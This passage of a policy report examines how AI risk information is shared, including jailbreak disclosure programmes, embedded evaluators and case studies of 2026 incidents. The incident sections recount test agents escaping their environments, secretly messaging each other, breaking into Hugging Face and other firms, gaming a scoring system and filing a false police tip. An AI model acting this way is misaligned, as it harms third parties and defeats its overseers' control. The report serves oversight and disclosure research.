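Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and also wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. In American aviation, these roles went to different agencies. Michael's department buys AI from the companies that would report to him, so they may worry about how a candid report would affect their next contract. CAISSI would be a more natural recipient for reports of near misses, with Michael's system reserved for emergencies that require action within hours.

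### What governments tell companies

Governments visibly share information mostly through public warnings. In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to probe Siemens controllers, which run industrial machinery. The agencies advised operators to install patches and disconnect the controllers from the internet where possible, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

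Any factory or water company can use such a warning without clearance or membership, so the warning cannot include much about who the attackers are or how the agencies found them. An AI developer would want to know which model wrote the scripts and what the attackers had asked for, so that the developer could search its own logs. Officials may tell developers such things privately, but there are no public statistics on how often they do.

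Governments can also tell the public how seriously to take a company's discovery. At the meeting on 3 December, the Force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent findings by AI companies about cryptography, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This reassurance was useful to a bank deciding whether to replace its systems quickly, but the short public statement gave the bank no way to check it.

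### Exchange between states

Governments have several ways to tell each other about AI risks, though there is more evidence that they use some than others. The best documented is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. Its members have run several joint tests, including one that examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud when used in different languages.

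The institutes learned how small differences in method change a result. For instance, a test that works in English may miss a failure in another language. This cooperation is real, but it concerns methods that the members are willing to publish. There is no public example of one institute using the network to warn the others about a dangerous model before its release.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers a common format for reporting AI incidents rather than a channel for sharing the reports. Its February 2025 framework has 29 items, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Seven are compulsory for anyone who uses the format. If a hospital's AI system gave wrong doses in Canada, officials in Singapore could compare the report with their own cases without first working out how the Canadians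 defined "serious".

The framework does not require countries to send reports. The OECD's public collection of incidents relies mainly on news articles, which suggests that there are still too few official reports to replace them. The pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October would be a good test of whether a few governments can fill in the same form and learn from the results.

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The published accounts do not specify which incidents should trigger a message. By early December, neither government had publicly described using the channel.

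It is difficult to decide which AI incidents call for an international response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments must escalate early enough for cooperation to help contain the damage, but that their current thresholds for escalating differ widely. Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese company and begins copying itself onto computers in American hospitals. American officials would want to know within hours which model it is and how to stop it. Chinese officials might still be trying to establish whether the agent was theirs, and a full answer would reveal what China's most advanced models can do.

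Officials might also choose not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart even though the two countries had a military hotline. The AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis. Regular test messages and exchanges about minor incidents would at least show whether the other side responds, and would give officials practice in deciding what they can safely say.

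## What researchers and civil society receive and contribute

People outside AI companies and governments also hold information about AI risks. Independent researchers find flaws in released models, users and journalists report harm, and employees sometimes raise concerns that their managers would rather keep private. Developers, in turn, publish test results and accounts of incidents. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let some outside researchers work with their internal systems as embedded evaluators.

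### When an outsider finds a flaw

In late 2023, researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 to repeat certain words a thousand times. It did so for a while, then produced nonsense mixed with parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a WIRED article reprinted by OAIMA, reports that the researchers worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before making it public.

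This case went well, but outsiders had no standard procedure to follow. In March 2025, more than 30 researchers, including some who had found the GPT-3.5 flaw, proposed one. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes their lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the researchers wanted a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre to coordinate the response when a flaw affects several developers.

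Testers need legal protection because they usually work through an account that the company can close. Trying to get harmful output from a model also often breaks the company's usage policy, even if the tester only wants to report the problem. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue or ban testers who avoided harming users, respected privacy and reported responsibly.

Suppose the team had found the GPT-3.5 flaw in late 2026 and reported it through FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and others released that July. The team would first answer three yes-or-no questions (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*): has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? The tool directs anyone who answers yes to the last question to the authorities instead of the rest of the form, because even possessing such material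 can be a crime. For the GPT-3.5 flaw, which leaked personal data, the answers would probably be no, yes and no.

The team would then identify the model and describe how to reproduce the leak. Developers also want to know the version and whether the team used the developer's website or another company's product, since the same model may behave differently in each. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The tool would suggest sending the report to OpenAI, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and the public incident databases. The team could add other developers, whose models might leak personal data in the same way. The coordinator could ask all the developers to check their models and agree on a publication date.

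When FLARE-AI was released, its demonstration version delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. To report a flaw to any other organisation, the researcher had to download the report and send it. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool gets more flaws fixed.

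There is clearly a need for a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Zhu and her co-authors estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

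### What developers offer outsiders

The table shows what someone who found a jailbreak could do in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A paid programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement covering all findings |
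| Anthropic | A similar paid programme for the same dangers | The researcher needs consent to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has fixed |
| Anthropic | An open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of its model Fable 5 | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; the researcher may tell other affected developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing |
| Google | A "thumbs-down" button or a form for illegal content | No promise of action and no place to describe the method |
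| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None; its programme excludes jailbreaks | |

An indefinite non-disclosure agreement can prevent a researcher from warning other developers. If a jailbreak works on models from both OpenAI and Google, a researcher who reports it through OpenAI's paid programme may not be allowed to tell Google.

Developers without a programme may ignore a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging such reports.

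Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the US government reportedly made it suspend access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that companies offer better terms when they are under outside pressure. One case is weak evidence for this, but Anthropic's two programmes show that a company can accept reports of jailbreaks without silencing the people who find them. Secrecy may be more justified for biological weapons, since a leaked method could do harm that no later fix would undo.

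### Public collections of incidents

Most people who encounter a harmful AI system are not researchers and would not know how to write a flaw report. The public usually learns of their experiences from journalists, and three collections gather accounts of such incidents in different ways.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MITRE's AI incident sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Published accounts that people submit and editors check | News articles that software collects | Reports from organisations |
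| Fields on the form, with compulsory ones in brackets | 19 (7) | 29 (7) | 53 (15) |
| Accepts anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |
| Offers a route to public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No |

The form details come from Longpre and colleagues. MITRE asks for much more on its form because the form is meant for organisations that can investigate what happened to their own systems. MITRE removes identifying details before sharing a report with other participants.

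The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors create an entry. If criminals clone a woman's voice and persuade her father to send them money, and three newspapers cover the story, the editors store each article as a report and attach all three to one incident. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. Then, without investigating the crime themselves, they write a short summary that separates allegations from established facts.

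If a bank employee had stopped the payment, the fraud would count as a near harm. But the editors do not usually count cases where a system's own safeguard worked as designed, so an AI agent's blocked attempt to leave its test environment would probably not qualify. It might still count as a near miss under the federal guidance of October 2026.

The AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). An undated NIST presentation, *AI Incident Database*, gives a count of 6,173 reports, but one incident may have dozens of reports.

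The best evidence about what the database misses is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries. Only 2% of the incidents happened before the AI system was deployed, and people caused 51% intentionally. Of the 426 incidents classified as malicious use, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common type of system was a deepfake video generator.

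These figures reflect what journalists cover as well as the harm AI causes. A fraud victim may talk to a reporter, but only the developer can see an agent misbehave during training. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn that an AI system was involved. The number of entries may also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. The database is therefore useful for finding examples of a particular harm, but a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

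The AI Incident Database also needs money. In January 2026 it announced, in *Funding the AIID Part 1*, a one-year trial in which a few AI safety and compliance organisations would become partners. The partners get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops. This may keep the database running as a public resource, but people harmed by AI have no comparable way to influence its development.

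### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can report events that never reach the press, including near misses, but they risk their jobs by doing so. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

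SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes a salesperson or an outside contractor who sees something alarming. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She is protected if she tells her manager, a colleague with the authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but not if she goes to a newspaper or a research group.

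Suppose an engineer learns that an AI agent entered another company's network and that her managers have decided to say nothing. If nobody was hurt, the event is probably not reportable under SB 53, and she may struggle to show that it posed a catastrophic danger. She might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

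European law is broader in some respects. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules protect contractors and former employees, as well as people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. But they do not protect an employee whose concern involves no breach of the law.

Neither system deals clearly with employees who share information with outside safety researchers. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in an outside report on the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

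### What developers publish

Developers inform the public mainly through system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. Some also publish accounts of incidents, and Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses the dangers of its models and how well it controls them. Readers can learn a lot from these documents but cannot tell what a developer left out.

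One partial remedy is to let an outsider read the full version. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so that readers, who cannot check that evidence, know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

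### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who reads a finished report relies on the company's choice of what to include. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

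In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

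A trial at OpenAI that summer had shown how much a company could keep from the public. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

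The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with that of Apollo Research, which will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
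| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
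| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Can dispute them in public | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The details about METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

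Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep an accurate, embarrassing account out of the report.

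OpenAI's other three agreements are even narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

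Critics say this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism seems fair, because someone who cannot read ordinary work messages or approach colleagues freely does not have an employee's access.

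Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic first chose Faculty and pays for its work. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A commercial stake gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending its client, though it does not make the evaluator's findings wrong.

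### Should civil society have a seat?

Embedded evaluators are technical specialists, and they do not represent people whom AI has harmed. Consumer groups, child safety organisations and others could represent those people if they had seats on the bodies through which companies share information about risks.

Researchers and civil society groups would draw attention to harms that companies tend to overlook. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, while fraud and deepfakes are prominent among the incidents the press reports. In one small example of what outsiders can add, child safety experts warned FLARE-AI's designers that people might accidentally pass on illegal images when reporting a flaw. Of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this.

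Civil society members could also hold companies to account by asking the Forum how many warnings each member sends and how many lead to a fix, and by objecting if a company never sends any.

The main argument against giving civil society groups a seat is that each added recipient might leak a dangerous method. Even organisations that specialise in handling AI companies' secrets attract attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A consumer group with ten employees would probably find it harder to protect a working jailbreak.

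Companies may also speak less openly in front of an organisation that campaigns against them or supports people who are suing them. The organisation may have to promise to keep what it hears confidential. If it then learned of a serious flaw, it could not warn the public without breaking that promise.

These objections are strong when members are discussing how to carry out an attack, but much weaker when they are deciding which harms to cover or reviewing how quickly they fix flaws. Civil society groups could take part in those last two tasks without seeing any jailbreaks, and there are several ways to give them enough information to do so well.

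**Delayed release** would let a company repair a flaw before outsiders hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers be free to describe a jailbreak in general terms once the company has fixed it or a set period has passed, but keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Without the set period, a company could delay publication forever by never declaring the flaw fixed.

Aggregate statistics reveal less about individual flaws but can hide a careless company. Suppose six developers receive the same warning and take 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 60 days to fix the flaw. The median is 4.5 days, even though one company left its users exposed for two months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them, which would expose the slow company. If companies object to being named, they could at least publish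 the longest delay.

**Cleared experts** could examine confidential material on behalf of everyone else. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even among its own staff (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent each participating company a private report, let the company decide which non-public information to disclose, and then wrote one public report. But experts who need a company's permission to return may become reluctant to criticise it, so they should have the right to say publicly that a company has withheld something important.

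A sharing body could combine these arrangements by seating civil society representatives on the board that sets its rules and having cleared experts check members' statistics against their actual warnings. If the experts found that members had fixed only 10 of 40 serious flaws, they could tell the board without describing the flaws.

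## How information moved in the incidents of 2026

Several developers admitted in 2026 that their AI agents had entered or misused other organisations' systems. Where the dates are known, they told the victims within nine days of discovering the incident, but discovering it could take months. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the victim noticed before the developer did.

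### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

The table combines information from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, and *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first notice from the victim, Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
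| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a test of hacking skills; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out |
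| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI that something was wrong in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
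| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs |

On 16 July Hugging Face knew a good deal about what the intruder had done but not who was behind it. It could not tell whether the attacker was using a company's model or one that anyone can download. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open model instead. OpenAI later gave it access to a programme for trusted defenders.

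The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same sequence based on the Black Hat talk, but dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, it would probably still have heard from OpenAI on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

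In the first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That account was less clear than the August report, which shows that the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and that nobody saw a link to Hugging Face until 20 July.

OpenAI also notified European Union authorities, according to GovAI, which does not say when. California officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold. Neither the EU's rules nor California's required anyone to share the lessons with other developers, who could learn them from OpenAI's website.

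### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the breach. The team that saw the agents' messages in late May did not pass on what it had seen, or at least did not convey why it mattered, to the people who handled the July alerts. Those people knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. But they did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating and reaching the internet, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

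Coordinated vulnerability disclosure worked well at this point. JFrog heard about the flaw in its software the day after the alert. But the agents soon found another flaw that neither company knew about, so the notice did not protect Hugging Face.

Hugging Face might have benefited from a different warning, about an incident in May. OpenAI's agents had found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and had used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but an early report could have prompted Hugging Face to search for exposed tokens and cancel them. The agents used 14 exposed credentials in July, though it is unclear how many were already public in May.

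Even with a sharing agreement between the companies, that warning would not have been passed on unless somebody at OpenAI had recognised its importance. The nuclear industry had the same problem before Three Mile Island.

OpenAI now requires staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail.

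### What the outside investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, who took no payment. The terms in the table come from the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes its limits in unusual detail.

| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
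|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | The events in May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack | The unreleased model that did most of it |
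| People | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to assess how OpenAI had handled the incident |
| Questions | What the agents did, why, and how they worked together | How training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards were adequate, and whether the repairs would work |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |

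To check whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators searched them for the agents that had written 100 messages picked at random from the board. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind more than 95% of the activity. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, and they substantially revised their report. If the work had ended after two days, the public would have received a poorer account, possibly without knowing it.

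Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Wijk and colleagues say the model made mistakes they did not catch for some time. Because it had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that some of its analysis was dishonest.

Still, the investigation corrected OpenAI's July statement, which said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. A developer that responded only by hiding the answers would have left that motive in place.

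OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect intellectual property. Other developers would have liked to have this context, because it might help them judge whether their own models are likely to do the same. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR's staff could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their work did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

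### What other developers could learn

The simplest and most valuable information was that agents in a test had broken into a real company. Once OpenAI announced this, every developer that ran similar tests had a reason to check its own records.

Anthropic started checking on 23 July, two days after the announcement, according to a letter to the company from members of Congress that Rep. Casar's office published. It found that its models had broken into three companies during tests, the earliest in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed the break-ins until that week. Anthropic told the companies on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The testing company Irregular had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding.

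In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, which dated from January. According to Anthropic, its earlier AI search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of tests with internet access. The outside review was useful even before the reviewers had read anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records more carefully.

If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time, it could have warned OpenAI six months before the attack on Hugging Face. A warning that test agents were attacking real companies might have persuaded OpenAI to watch its tests more closely. Anthropic's fix would not have helped OpenAI, because Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, while OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach it.

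Hugging Face's first notice left open how far customers and partners were affected, which Dubach argues was the right level of certainty at that stage. The company published a more detailed technical reconstruction 11 days later, on 27 July. The same day, the Cloud Security Alliance, an association of security professionals, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed. It was written for organisations that use AI agents, so the lessons quickly reached people outside the AI industry.

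OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August, 36 days after its announcement. They show that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Another developer that uses the same test could act on this by removing the tasks that appear impossible, or by rewarding its agents for reporting that they are stuck.

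### How long each step took

The table divides each case into three intervals. Detection is when the developer realised what its own agents had done, which was 20 July in the Hugging Face case. The Medicare and Google figures come from the security executive's opinion article in TechRadar, discussed earlier, and the companies or victims would need to confirm them.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice of the victim | Notice to publication |
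|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, from 11 July) | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Three companies (Anthropic, earliest in April) | About 3 months for the earliest | 4 days at most | 3 days |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic, January) | About 7 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic, 18 July) | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic, May and August) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
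| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI, date unknown) | Unknown, but 84 days from event to notice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google, May) | Unknown, but about 4 months from event to confirmation | Unknown | Unknown |

The **Philadelphia** incident has the most complete record. One of Anthropic's models was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a police form with invented information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data but didn't cover submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam, so no investigator saw it.

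The police were unlikely to discover the problem themselves, because the tip appeared to come from an ordinary person. Direct notice from the developer was the only channel likely to work, and it worked once Anthropic knew about the tip. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had waited 81 days, 72 of them before Anthropic found the tip.

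A reporting deadline would therefore have helped only a little. If a law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of on 7 October. Regular checks of what test agents had submitted to live websites could have saved two months.

The same calculation is impossible for **the Medicare portal** because the date of detection is missing. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the notice from day 84 to day 10 if OpenAI discovered the breach after a week, but only to day 83 if OpenAI discovered it on day 80. Australian officials would need to know which is closer to the truth before deciding whether to demand faster notices or better monitoring. The direct channel to the government eventually worked, but nothing seems to have alerted officials sooner.

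In **the visa case**, Anthropic's model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News. Anthropic informed the State Department and the White House, but its public report did not name the website, and journalists learned the details from a State Department official. If Anthropic had caught the May application, it could have fixed the test before August without outside help.

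The August applications also show how narrowly a company can apply a lesson. By then Anthropic knew that its test agents had reached live systems, but its July search had covered only tests of hacking skills. The visa and police forms belonged to a different kind of test. Companies could easily respond just as narrowly to a warning from another company, checking only the kind of test it mentioned.

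Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It is unclear when Google or the three companies first knew. If Google knew in May, it could have warned OpenAI well before the July tests began, and the missing channel was one for developers to share information quickly with each other. If Google found out only in September, it had no information to share before those tests.

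### What the victims needed

Evidence can be lost when victims are notified late. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Australian officials waited 84 days for notice, so if they followed that practice, they would have had six days left to save the records of the breach. The three companies in Google's case might have had no records left to examine unless they had noticed the intrusion themselves.

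TechRadar argues that the federal guidance of October 2026 addresses developers and not the people harmed by their agents. The guidance tells developers to notify victims, but it asks them to cancel only the passwords and permissions they control, so victims have to find and cancel the rest. TechRadar advises organisations to keep logs longer, make it easy for developers to contact them, and report an agent's break-in as they would any other cyberattack.

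That is reasonable advice for a company with a security team. Hugging Face could reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, with help from outside specialists. A small business would probably depend on the developer to explain what had happened, and the developer might have only just found out itself. The guidance could help such victims more by listing what a notice should contain, including the times of the agent's actions, the accounts it used and anything it left behind.

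### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked in these incidents. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after recognising it, although California's law did not require a report. It later published 37 pages of technical findings and let outsiders publish another 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's initial announcement also led Anthropic to find three break-ins that the affected companies had missed and might otherwise never have known about.

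Critics reply that the public should not have to depend on a company's goodwill. Common Dreams quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute as saying "we cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information". David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, objected to praising OpenAI for admitting a danger it had created. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic complained that it had refused to give them information they requested about its three break-ins.

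Both sides have evidence because they are looking at different intervals. The companies were slow to discover the incidents but fairly quick to disclose them once they knew. A duty to report would do little to speed up detection unless it came with a duty to monitor agents during tests.

But the quick notices are weaker evidence of goodwill than they seem. By the time OpenAI recognised its role, Hugging Face had already published its notice and reported the incident to law enforcement, and its records contained OpenAI's server name. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Staying silent would have been very risky for OpenAI. Anthropic's July notices are a better test of goodwill, since none of the three victims knew that anything had happened, though these notices also came in a week when every AI company was under scrutiny.

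Disclosure also exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit over the breach, brought by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit, but it may still make other developers more reluctant to disclose incidents.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can count the incidents that companies keep to themselves. The TechRadar article puts the number of documented incidents at over 80, including about 30 that developers had disclosed. METR had documented 44 by the time The Decoder wrote about its proposal, using a definition that also covers agents that faked results. These totals leave out incidents that a developer discovered and concealed, and those that nobody has discovered.

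The table of delays also leaves out any concealed incidents. If a developer found a break-in and never told the victim, the second interval would have no end, but the case would not appear in the table. Anthropic appears more often than OpenAI or Google, which may mean only that it searched more of its records or published more of what it found.
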